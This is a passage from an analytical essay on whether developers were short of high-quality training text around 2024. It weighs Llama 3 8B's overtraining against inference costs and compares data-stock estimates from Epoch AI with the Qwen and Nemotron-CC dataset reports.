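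The same authors also treat overtraining as a reason text will run out sooner. They estimate that if developers overtrained frontier models 5x, text would become a bottleneck about a year earlier than in their main forecast. They add that models close to the frontier tend to be less overtrained, because overtraining a very large model is expensive.

Nesov also thought there was enough text, at least for the largest runs. The post *The data wall is important* claimed that the best models were already trained on nearly all the high-quality data available. Nesov replied in 2024 that developers could repeat text, and that people rarely heard about repetition because there was still enough unique data for training at the scale of the time. He named code as an exception, since the developers of StarCoder 2, a programming model, had gone over their data up to five times.

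But Nesov made another exception for "cheaper inference with overtrained models", which was the purpose of Llama 3 8B. In his view, text will run short soonest for heavily overtrained small models. He agrees that text was not holding back the largest runs, but his reasons are repetition and the cost of compute, not the overtraining of small models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the figure of 15 trillion tokens as a sign that text was running out. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he compared it with Common Crawl, a public web archive that holds more than 100 trillion raw tokens. He wrote that fairly simple removal of duplicates leaves 30 trillion, which he said implied that Llama 3 "would already be using basically all the data".

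By his own numbers, Llama 3 used half. Calling that "basically all" assumes that much of the other half is too poor to use, and he doesn't estimate how much. Common Crawl is also only part of the web. Villalobos and colleagues put it at 130 trillion tokens before any cleaning and the indexed web at 510 trillion. His point about code is better. He puts all public code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, in the low trillions of tokens. Code made up 17 percent of the Llama 3 mix, or about 2.7 trillion tokens of the flagship's training. Some of that came from ordinary web pages and some may have been repeated, but Meta was probably much closer to the limit for code than for text in general.

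The newsletter AI Snake Oil made a similar claim, that companies were already using all the readily available sources, and estimated how much text YouTube, one proposed new source, could add. Transcripts of its roughly 150 billion minutes of video would come to between 19 and 30 trillion tokens if people spoke at a normal rate throughout. But most of the video is music, still images or game footage, so even before filtering, the newsletter estimated much less than the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 already used. This is a fair reason to doubt that one large new source would transform the supply, but it doesn't show that developers needed one in 2024.

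After the release of Llama 3, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that training on so many tokens makes real the idea that "you should train on all the data you have" or fall behind. If developers followed that rule, outsiders could use the number of tokens a small model was trained on to estimate roughly how much text its developer had collected, but not to tell whether the developer wanted more.

Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI comes from looking at different dates. If his 30 trillion tokens were all the good text available, they would be enough, at 20 tokens per parameter, for a compute-optimal run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about seven times the compute of the Llama 3 flagship. Compute would then have been the scarcer input in 2024, as Villalobos and colleagues wrote. But with compute growing fourfold each year, a developer that started at the flagship's scale would have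 needed all 30 trillion tokens for a compute-optimal run after about a year and a half.

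## Why a developer overtrains: the cost of inference

Llama 3 8B would have been a poor use of Meta's chips if training were all that mattered, because a larger model could have reached the same loss with much less compute. Meta acknowledged this in its announcement, but wrote that developers generally prefer small models because they are much more efficient during inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. Touvron and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the best model at a given level of performance is the one that is fastest at inference, even if another is faster to train.

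A developer pays for training once but for inference on every request, so whether overtraining saves money depends on how much people use the model.

### Adding inference to the bill

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this reason into a calculation. For each token, inference takes only about two operations per parameter, compared with six in training. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and then reads and writes T tokens over its lifetime, the total is:

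total compute = 6ND + 2NT

Hoffmann's group fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss, whereas Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the model size and token count with the lowest total compute. They assumed that two models with the same loss would get the same requests, and that the developer could estimate T before training.

Near the compute-optimal size, a slightly smaller model needs more text to reach the same loss, but its training compute hardly changes. Its inference compute, however, falls in proportion to its size. Any expected use at all therefore makes the cheapest model somewhat smaller than the compute-optimal one, and heavier use makes it smaller still. With the loss formula, the cheapest combination satisfies this condition:

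(α · A/N^α) / (β · B/D^β) = 1 + T/(3D)

The left side is the reduction in loss from one percent more parameters divided by the reduction from one percent more tokens. Without inference the two reductions are equal, which is the usual compute-optimal condition. If the model will process three times as many tokens in use as in training, the right side is 2, so the developer should shrink the model until one percent more parameters would lower the loss twice as much as one percent more tokens. The equations have no general exact solution, and Sardana and colleagues solve them numerically.

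Their main example is a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters that will process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training it on 577 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, and inference takes another 5.2 × 10²². A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with about 1.24 trillion training tokens. This raises training compute to 5.2 × 10²² FLOP but cuts inference compute to 2.8 × 10²², so total compute falls by 17 percent. If a 30-billion-parameter model would process 10 trillion tokens in use, replacing it with a 13.6-billion-parameter model of the same quality, trained on 2.84 times as much text, cuts total compute by 28 percent.

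Light use only slightly changes the best model size and amount of training text. If a developer wants to match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and expects to process only 100 billion tokens in use, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18 percent more text.

All these figures use the constants that Hoffmann's group originally published, which came from the fit that stopped too early. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the text penalty falls faster as tokens are added, so replacing parameters with text works better. With the refitted constants, a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model needs only 260 billion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model matches it with 577 billion. At 2 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model saves about 28 percent of total compute instead of 17, so the correction strengthens the case for overtraining.

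### Why generating text costs more than the operation count suggests

Counting operations understates the cost of inference, because chips are much less efficient when generating text. A chip can process many tokens at once in training and when reading a user's prompt, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time, reading all the model's parameters from memory for each new token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the time per token on a single chip as the time to read the parameters or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer.

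At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 chip reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so it needs about 5 milliseconds to read all the parameters once, whether it is serving one user or a hundred. With few users, the chip spends most of that time waiting for data.

According to Sardana and colleagues, developers achieve 40 to 60 percent of a chip's peak speed in training, but as little as about 1 percent in generation. They repeated their calculation in dollars, assuming 50 percent for training and for reading prompts and 1 percent for generation. They used 2023 chip rental prices and assumed that each parameter is stored in one byte for inference and that an average request has a 70-token prompt and a 215-token answer.

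| Compute-optimal model to match | Tokens processed in use | Replacement with the least compute | Replacement with the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 276 billion training tokens | 200 billion | 5.4 billion parameters, 367 billion tokens; saves 2.6% of compute | 2.9 billion parameters, 929 billion tokens; saves 34% of cost |
| 30 billion parameters, 1.56 trillion training tokens | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion parameters, 3.27 trillion tokens; saves 16% | 8.6 billion parameters, 12.1 trillion tokens; saves 58% |
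| 70 billion parameters, 4.26 trillion training tokens | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion parameters, 7.92 trillion tokens; saves 12% | 21.5 billion parameters, 27 trillion tokens; saves 54% |

The cheapest replacement for the 30-billion-parameter model has 8.6 billion parameters and is trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, which makes it similar to Llama 3 8B. Its ratio of about 1,400 tokens per parameter is far higher than the Chinchilla rule recommends, but it keeps total cost down for a model that answers 17.5 billion requests.

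However, the 1 percent assumption is severe. A provider with many users can process their requests together, reading the parameters once for all of them. Erdil finds that, for short requests at practical speeds, chips are 3 to 5 times less efficient when generating text than when reading prompts, whereas the dollar calculation assumes a factor of 50. A busy provider's best choice therefore probably lies between the two columns of replacements.

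### Whether small models keep improving

The calculation works only if a small model keeps improving at hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's group had hardly gone beyond 100. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling without a plateau, and average scores on a large set of tasks kept rising. The lower the loss already was, the more a given reduction raised the score. This fits Meta's report of steady improvement up to 15 trillion tokens.

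Only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. The 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500 tokens per parameter, and the 6-billion-parameter model was tried only at 20. No run combined a model about the size of Llama 3 8B with a ratio near its 1,875 tokens per parameter.

The gains from very long training were also smaller than standard fits predict. Sardana and colleagues first fitted the loss formula to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then added progressively longer runs. The predicted curves got flatter each time, so a formula fitted only to ordinary runs overestimates the value of extra text in very long ones. None of the fits described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

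Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, are more optimistic about prediction. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public datasets and at ratios of 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the loss formula in terms of training compute C and tokens per parameter M, assuming that the exponents for model size and text are equal:

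L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

The ratio M appears only in the bracket, so a given degree of overtraining multiplies the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same factor, relative to compute-optimal training, whether the model is large or small. A fit to five small runs predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 percent, although that model took 300 times as much compute as those runs.

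The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one of the five small runs had 320 tokens per parameter. The fit therefore included some heavy overtraining, unlike the fits that Sardana and colleagues criticize. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) also reports that including overtrained runs is critical for an accurate fit. But 640 tokens per parameter is only a third of the ratio for Llama 3 8B, which Gadre and colleagues call a notable outlier.

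### Llama 3 8B against a larger model

The refitted constants allow an estimate of how much extra compute Meta spent on training, and how much use of the model would make up for it. They give a loss of about 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal model with that loss would have about 34 billion parameters.

| | Llama 3 8B | Compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss |
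|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 33.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 0.645 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Compute per token in use (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |

Llama 3 8B took 5.5 times as much training compute as the larger model, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP more. It uses about 5.2 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token at inference, so it makes up the difference after 11.4 trillion tokens. At 285 tokens per request, that is 40 billion requests. A service that processed 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in a little over three years.

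Even past this break-even point, a model between 8 and 34 billion parameters can need less total compute than Llama 3 8B. For 11.4 trillion tokens of use, a model with 13 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion training tokens would reach the same loss with 43 percent less total compute than either the 8B or the 34B model. Under the condition Sardana and colleagues derive, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens minimizes total compute only at about 190 trillion tokens of use. Saving compute alone is therefore a rather weak explanation of the 8B model, unless Meta expected enormous demand.

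The explanation is better once the calculation includes the inefficiency of generation. If each operation costs 3 to 5 times as much in generation as in training, as Erdil estimates, the break-even point drops to between 2.3 and 3.8 trillion generated tokens, and Llama 3 8B becomes the cheapest choice at 38 to 63 trillion. Under the prices and speeds that Sardana and colleagues assume, an operation costs about 14 times as much on average during inference as in training, so the break-even point is 0.8 trillion tokens and the 8B model becomes the cheapest choice at about 14 trillion.

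All these numbers depend on a loss formula fitted to DeepMind's models and text from 2022 and applied far outside the range of that data. Sardana and colleagues found that such fits overestimate the value of extra text. If this one does too, Llama 3 8B has a higher loss than predicted, and a smaller compute-optimal model could match it. If the model's text penalty were twice as large as the formula predicts, the equivalent compute-optimal model would have 22 billion parameters instead of 34 billion, and the break-even point would double to about 23 trillion tokens.

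There may also be a limit to how far a developer can shrink a model. In a 2023 essay, Harm de Vries proposed that a model below about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size can never match the compute-optimal model, however much text it is trained on. Llama 3 8B would fall below that limit, with 24 percent of the parameters of its compute-optimal equivalent. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for a limit at 30 percent, because their models' losses kept falling. But the loss formula still implies a limit, since extra text does not reduce the size penalty. With the refitted constants, that limit is 15 percent, so no amount of text would let an 8-billion-parameter model match a compute-optimal model with more than about 55 billion parameters.

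Two models with the same loss may not be equally useful. Gadre and colleagues predicted average scores over 17 tasks from the loss quite accurately, but their predictions for single tasks were often far off. An 8B and a 34B model with the same loss could differ noticeably in, for example, how many facts they remember.

### Repeated attempts at the same question

Another reason to overtrain is that users can have a model attempt the same problem many times and keep a correct answer if one appears. For a fixed amount of inference compute, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, from April 2026, accounts for the number of attempts in the choice of model size.

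The measure of success is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if a single attempt succeeds with probability p. The developer chooses the model size N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together, within one compute budget for training, 6ND, and another for inference, 2Nk. More attempts only partly make up for a weak model, because if p is close to zero, even many attempts mostly fail.

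The experiments used 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. Porian and colleagues had trained 85 of them for an earlier study, and the other 21 were new and heavily overtrained. When training compute was fixed at 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and every model had the same inference compute, the best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for one with 455 million.

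The smaller model's inference budget allowed 27 attempts, compared with about two for the larger one. The smaller model had trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter, an even higher ratio than Llama 3 8B's. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning, which is brief additional training on a particular task, but the best degree of overtraining was somewhat lower. This is consistent with earlier evidence that very long training makes a model harder to fine-tune.

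This is good evidence that repeated attempts favour smaller models, but the conditions were generous. Counting a problem as solved when any attempt is correct assumes that someone can identify the correct one. That is realistic for a program that has to pass tests, but much less so for an open question. All the models were also far smaller than Llama 3 8B, and both kinds almost always failed on some tasks, such as OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, where the scores were 1.4 percent and 0.3 percent. The result can't have been Meta's reason for overtraining in 2024, but it suggests that the motive has grown stronger since.

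### Memory, speed and open release

A developer may also need a small model because a large one doesn't fit on the user's hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 8B needs 16 gigabytes for its parameters, and the equivalent 34-billion-parameter model needs 68. Touvron and colleagues stressed in 2023 that LLaMA 13B could run on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, and hoped this would widen access to language models.

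Bian and colleagues think that developers in practice choose a model's size by the memory of the device it will run on. They also consider Sardana and colleagues' method impractical, because it requires estimating how many tokens a model will process in its lifetime. In their own version, which leaves out total compute, the developer sets upper limits on parameters, training tokens and response time, and looks for the lowest loss within them. Since more fresh text always lowers the loss in the formula, the best token count is the maximum allowed.

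If Meta weighed training costs against expected use, it may have stopped at 15 trillion tokens because more text was no longer worth the compute. If Meta instead chose the model's size to fit the available memory and then trained it on all the text it had prepared, the token count reflects the size of the dataset.

Speed also matters to users. Erdil finds that, as a rule of thumb, a model's maximum serving speed falls with the square root of its size. He cites top speeds on Nvidia chips of about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, at 20 cents per million tokens, and 150 for Llama 3 70B, at 90 cents. By this rule, a 34-billion-parameter model would run at about half the speed of the 8B model.

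But a model's speed also depends on its shape. Bian and colleagues found that response times can differ by a factor of up to 3.5 between models of the same size. A model's layers work one after another, so a shallow, wide model can answer faster than a deep, narrow one with the same number of parameters. In their measurements, MiniCPM-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, with 14 billion. A developer who wants faster answers can therefore change the model's shape as well as shrink it.

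Small models can also make large ones faster. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those it accepts. Erdil estimates that if Llama 3 8B proposes the tokens and 80 percent are accepted, a provider could serve Llama 3 70B 66 percent faster and the 405-billion-parameter flagship twice as fast at the same cost per token. The large model should accept more tokens from a better small model. Even a developer that cares mainly about its flagship can therefore benefit from a good small model, though nobody has shown that Meta trained the 8B model for this purpose.

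Meta released the models openly, so whoever runs a downloaded copy pays for the inference. According to InfoQ (2024), Meta claimed over 1.2 million downloads of Llama 3 in the first week, and more than 600 derivative models by other developers. If every download had been of the 8B model, each copy would have needed to process about 9.5 million tokens to reach the total of 11.4 trillion. Many copies probably processed far fewer, while a few large providers may have processed most of the tokens. Either way, most of the savings from overtraining went to others, and Meta's return was wide adoption of its models. That aim fits the reason given in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, that the small models perform better than compute-optimal ones at the same inference budget.

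### Motive and means

Inference costs give a developer a reason to overtrain, and a large supply of text makes it possible, so evidence for one does not count against the other. The imaginary compute-poor developer has plenty of text, but it would not have this reason to overtrain if nobody was going to use its small model. A company with billions of users would have a reason to overtrain, but a few hundred billion tokens would not be enough text to do it.

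Gadre and colleagues did not train a 1.4-billion-parameter model at Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters because they lacked both the compute and the text. The run would have needed about 2.8 trillion tokens, more than the public datasets of the time contained. They also say it is unclear whether Meta trained Llama 3 8B on its text only once.

Sardana and colleagues study a developer who is "data rich" but short of compute, which they call the opposite of having to repeat text. Their calculation shows how such a developer should use its text. It assumes a plentiful supply, so it can't show that any developer was in that position. Explaining Llama 3 8B by inference costs therefore doesn't establish how much text Meta had.

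The cost of inference also explains why Meta went far beyond the compute-optimal 160 billion tokens better than it explains why Meta stopped at about 15 trillion. Under the condition Sardana and colleagues derive, with the refitted constants and a plain count of operations, 15 trillion training tokens are optimal for an 8-billion-parameter model if it will process 190 trillion tokens in use, and for a 70-billion-parameter model if it will process about 65 trillion. Meta trained both models on the same number of tokens. It may have expected the small model to get about three times as much use, but the convenience of preparing a single dataset is a simpler explanation.

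Inference compute matters most to the second step of the argument from overtraining, that a developer doesn't put a scarce input to a low-value use. If Llama 3 8B is heavily used, it is more than a by-product of Meta's flagship, and its 15 trillion training tokens weren't wasted. Over 100 trillion tokens of use, it would save about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP compared with the 34-billion-parameter model, even after subtracting the extra compute used to train it. That is more than six times its total training compute. So even if training did use text up, a developer short of text might have good reason to train a small model on 15 trillion tokens.

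Heavy use also increases the amount of text a developer wants. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 23 times as many tokens as its compute-optimal equivalent would have needed. Sardana and colleagues calculate the lowest-cost way to match the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and process 10 trillion tokens in use. Their answer is to train a 21.5-billion-parameter model on 27 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Meta used for any Llama 3 model. A developer following that plan could run short of good text even with a model that small.

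## How much good text a 15-trillion-token run reveals

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which sets a minimum for how much text it had, whatever its reason for stopping there. The total counts repeated text, so the minimum is 15 trillion distinct tokens if Meta used everything once, but 3.75 trillion if it used everything four times.

The actual supply can also be much larger than the minimum, because a developer may leave text out of a small model's training. Google apparently did this with Gemma 2. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), it trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens of mainly English data, the 9-billion model on 8 trillion, and the 2-billion model on 2 trillion. An estimate of Google's supply based only on the smallest model's training data would have been less than a sixth of the amount used for the largest.

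A minimum of 15 trillion tokens matters mainly because a forecast from 2022 had put the whole stock of good text lower than that.

### The forecast of 10 trillion good tokens

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality English text before 2026. They first extrapolated the past growth of training sets, which gave a median date of mid-2024 and a 90 percent interval from mid-2023 to autumn 2025. When they calculated the size of future training sets from expected compute and the Chinchilla rule, the median moved to early 2024. Low-quality text would last until 2032 by the first method and 2040 by the second.

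The forecasters estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI. They assumed that good text was a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Because curated collections are small, this assumption kept the estimate low.

The prediction about demand was accurate. Training sets passed 10 trillion tokens in spring 2024, with DBRX and Llama 3. But the estimate of supply was too low, and developers did not run out of text. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, reported training sets of 18 trillion tokens later that year and 36 trillion in 2025.

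Epoch AI attributes its later, much higher estimate to two findings from 2023. The first was that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections. Since the web is far larger than any collection of books or papers, this raised the estimate of good text fivefold. The second was that developers can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the estimate by another 2 to 5. Multiplying 10 trillion by both factors gives 100 to 250 trillion tokens, below Epoch AI's final estimate of 300 trillion.

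Only the finding about web text raises the estimate of distinct text, from 10 trillion tokens to about 50 trillion. Repetition only allows longer training on the same text. The 2022 forecast mentioned that developers might learn to extract good text from poor sources, but its dates were based on the assumption of no major innovations of this kind.

### The 2024 estimates and their margins

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give around 440 trillion tokens. When they ran simulations that allowed for the uncertainty in each number, the median was 510 trillion.

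The estimate for the whole web, which includes closed platforms and private messages that search engines can't reach, came from a different method. It started with an estimate of how much text people uploaded in 2024, between 180 and 500 trillion tokens, scaled that by the number of internet users in other years, and added up the years.

| Stock of text | Central estimate (tokens) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
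| Common Crawl, before quality filtering | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion (95%) |
| Indexed web, before quality filtering | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion (95%) |
| Whole web, before quality filtering | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion (95%) |
| Public text after adjusting for quality and repetition | about 300 trillion | 100–1,000 trillion (90%) |

Meta runs several of the largest closed platforms, whose text could add to its supply, but Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will use much of this text. They expect social media text to be of substantially lower quality than ordinary web pages, and training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy.

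Their estimate that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of web text relies on only a few filtering experiments. In one, Marion and colleagues got the best results by discarding half of an already cleaned dataset, which left about 10 percent of the original text. The range is therefore a judgement about what filters of that time could do, and a better filter would change it.

The 300 trillion figure is 20 times the length of the Llama 3 run, but it includes repetition. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition could stretch a stock of text by a factor of about 3 to 5, so 300 trillion effective tokens correspond to perhaps 60 to 100 trillion distinct ones. That is four to seven times what Meta used, if Meta repeated nothing. For Common Crawl alone, applying the usable share gives 13 to 52 trillion tokens, and 15 trillion is near the bottom of that range.

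In May 2026, the page where Villalobos and colleagues published the estimate still gave about 300 trillion tokens. Developers' accounts of their own training sets are now also informative about supply, because they show how a developer reaches 15 or 36 trillion tokens.

### What Llama 3's tokens consisted of

Meta gave a rough breakdown in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Applied to 15 trillion tokens, the shares come to the following amounts.

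| Kind of text | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 50% | 7.5 trillion |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 25% | 3.75 trillion |
| Code | 17% | 2.55 trillion |
| Languages other than English | 8% | 1.2 trillion |

Before setting these shares, Meta kept only the latest version of the page at each web address and then removed near-identical documents across the entire dataset. Accidental repetition should therefore be rare, and most repetition probably came from deliberate choices about the mix. During training, Meta increased the shares of mathematics and of other languages, added more recent web pages, and cut back subsets it had come to consider lower in quality. Meta must have had other text to replace what it cut, although the replacement may have included more passes over the same mathematics.

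A 15-trillion-token run is closer to the 2022 forecast than the totals suggest, because the forecast covered English text. Without code and other languages, the run has 11.25 trillion tokens, barely more than 10 trillion. If one eighth of those were repeats, as in the first LLaMA mix, about 9.8 trillion would be distinct.

This would be an odd defence of the forecast, though. If 10 trillion tokens were all the good English text in existence, Meta would have had to collect practically every good book, paper and web page by early 2024, while also discarding frequently repeated passages that its own staff considered good. Google would have had to do much the same for the 13 trillion mainly English tokens of Gemma 2. The 2024 runs make it very unlikely that only about 10 trillion tokens of good text existed. They are weaker evidence of how much there is, because Meta and Google may each have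 been close to the limit of what they could collect at the quality they wanted.

### Lowering the quality bar

In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team tried lowering its quality standard to get more text. Its report is one of the few public accounts of how useful the extra few trillion tokens were.

The Qwen2 team enlarged its training set from 3 trillion tokens to 7 trillion, mainly by adding code, mathematics and text in other languages (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2 Technical Report*). It then relaxed the quality threshold and got 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on these was not significantly better than one trained on the 7 trillion. The team suspected that more data does not necessarily help, and because of the training cost, it used the smaller, better set for its larger models.

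This could mean that Alibaba ran out of good text at around 7 trillion tokens, but the result could have been the same if the additional text had been excellent. Under the refitted loss formula, going from 7 trillion to 12 trillion fresh tokens of equal quality lowers a model's loss by only about 0.007, whatever its size. Noise in benchmark scores could easily hide a difference that small. The team gave no scores for the comparison and did not state the size of the test model, so outsiders can't tell whether the additional 5 trillion tokens were poor or whether the model would have gained little from more text of any quality.

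The compute required also explains the team's choice without any assumption about quality. Training the 72-billion-parameter flagship on 12 trillion tokens instead of 7 trillion would have taken 71 percent more compute for that small expected gain.

The smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, did get the 12 trillion tokens. With half a billion parameters, it had 24,000 tokens per parameter, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla ratio and almost 13 times the ratio of Llama 3 8B. The run still used only about 1 percent of the flagship's compute. But the team had lowered its quality standards to get that much text. A developer can therefore train a model at a very high ratio of tokens to parameters even when it is short of text it considers good.

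### Better filters, scanned documents and synthetic text

A few months later, the same team reported using 18 trillion tokens for its next generation of models. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the team used Qwen2 models to judge each piece of text on several criteria, which removed more poor text and kept more good text that the earlier filter had discarded. If so, Alibaba's usable supply grew in 2024 without any change to the web, because the supply of good text depends partly on how well a developer can recognise it.

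The team also adjusted its mix much as Meta had. It found that shopping, social media and entertainment pages were heavily over-represented on the web and often contained repetitive, template-based or machine-written text, so it reduced their share and increased that of technology, science and academic research. This suggests that the team, like Meta, was not desperate for tokens.

Some of the growth came from synthetic text, which the team produced with its own larger models, particularly for mathematics, code and factual knowledge. The team did not publish what proportion was synthetic. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which covers the related programming models, presents synthetic text as a promising answer to the "anticipated scarcity of training data". The word "anticipated" suggests that, at least for code, the team expected a shortage but did not yet face one.

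By 2025 the count had doubled again. All Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion parameters to 235 billion, went through about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, as the team reports in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is 4,500 tokens per parameter, well over twice the ratio of Llama 3 8B. Besides adding 90 languages, the team enlarged its text pool in two ways:

- It trained a model that can read images to extract the text from a large number of PDF-like documents, and had another model correct the results. This produced trillions of additional tokens.
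- It had three Qwen2.5 models write trillions of tokens in the form of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and pieces of code.

Text from documents adds to the supply, because people wrote it and an estimate based on the plain text of web pages probably misses much of it. Synthetic text is different, because a model that writes a textbook draws on what it learned from earlier text. It may present that material in a more useful form, but a trillion synthetic tokens are not evidence that developers found another trillion tokens of human writing.

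"Trillions" means at least 2 trillion in each case, so these two methods produced at least 4 trillion of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, and possibly several times that number. Meta mentions no synthetic text in its account of the Llama 3 pretraining mix. The increase from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 36 trillion in 2025 therefore overstates how much more human-written text developers had found, by an amount Alibaba has not disclosed.

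### Nvidia's case that strict filters leave too little

Alibaba had found little benefit in a looser filter, but a few months later Nvidia researchers argued in *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) that the popular strict filters leave too little distinct text for long training runs. They examined two public datasets of English web text, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Both discard about 90 percent of the text using classifiers, small models that score documents for quality, and what remains contains many near-duplicates. DCLM has 3.8 trillion tokens, but only about 1 trillion are distinct, and FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion, of which about 0.2 trillion are distinct. A 15-trillion-token run on DCLM alone would go over the same distinct text about 15 times, far more than the roughly four passes after which earlier experiments had found clearly diminishing returns.

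Su and colleagues tried to get more good text from the same source, 99 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024. They changed the program that extracts text from web pages and stopped applying simple hand-written rules to documents that a classifier had already judged good. In a test on 13 snapshots, these two changes produced 57 percent more high-quality tokens. They also scored each document with three classifiers and used the highest score, which raised the share of text that counts as high-quality from about 10 percent to 25 percent.

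Combining the classifiers helped so much because they agree on few of the documents they rate as high-quality. Su and colleagues collected every document in one snapshot that either the DCLM or the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as high-quality, and both had chosen only 10 percent of them. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours educational pages, while DCLM's was trained on instruction-style text and popular explanations from Reddit. Any estimate of how much good text exists therefore depends heavily on the classifier used.

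Finally, Su and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite documents. It rewrote poor documents as cleaner, encyclopedia-style prose and good ones in five ways, including as summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. From 451 billion tokens of good text, it produced about 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens, which added hardly any new information. The complete dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are distinct original text and 1.9 trillion are synthetic.

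To compare the datasets, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models for 1 trillion tokens each. Web text made up 73 percent of the training mix, and the rest was the same for every model.

| Web text in the mix | Total tokens | Distinct original tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
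| Nemotron-CC, complete | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part only | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

In these short runs, quality mattered much more than quantity. The complete dataset has over four times as much distinct text as DCLM but scored about the same. Its best part, with 0.6 trillion distinct tokens, scored highest by a clear margin.

The case for a larger dataset depends on longer runs. Su and colleagues at Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's model of the same size and training length. Nvidia's model scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Meta's. Their averages over ten tests were much closer, at 64.7 for Nvidia's model and 64.2 for Meta's. Meta's model was ahead on six of the ten tests, and MMLU accounts for nearly all of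 the difference in the averages.

This is good evidence that a developer can match Llama 3.1 8B with a public web dataset as the largest component of the training data, but much weaker evidence that strict filtering would have failed. Meta's and Nvidia's models differ in much more than their web text, and Su and colleagues did not train a 15-trillion-token model on strictly filtered, repeated text for comparison. In one of their shorter experiments, a mix with eight passes over the best documents did better, averaging 55.8 compared with 52.5 for a mix that included more ordinary and poor documents. Replacing four of the eight passes with synthetic versions raised the average only to 56.7.

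### How little distinct text a long run can need

Nvidia's run also lets us estimate how much distinct web text lay behind its 15 trillion training tokens. Su and colleagues trained the model in two phases. In the first, 59 percent of 9 trillion tokens came from the medium and better tiers of Nemotron-CC. In the second, 31 percent of 6 trillion tokens came from its top tier and the synthetic text made from it. Together, these come to about 7.2 trillion tokens. The medium and better tiers hold about 3.1 trillion tokens of original text and 1.5 trillion of synthetic text, so the model was trained on this material about one and a half times on average. The other 7.8 trillion tokens came from outside Nemotron-CC.

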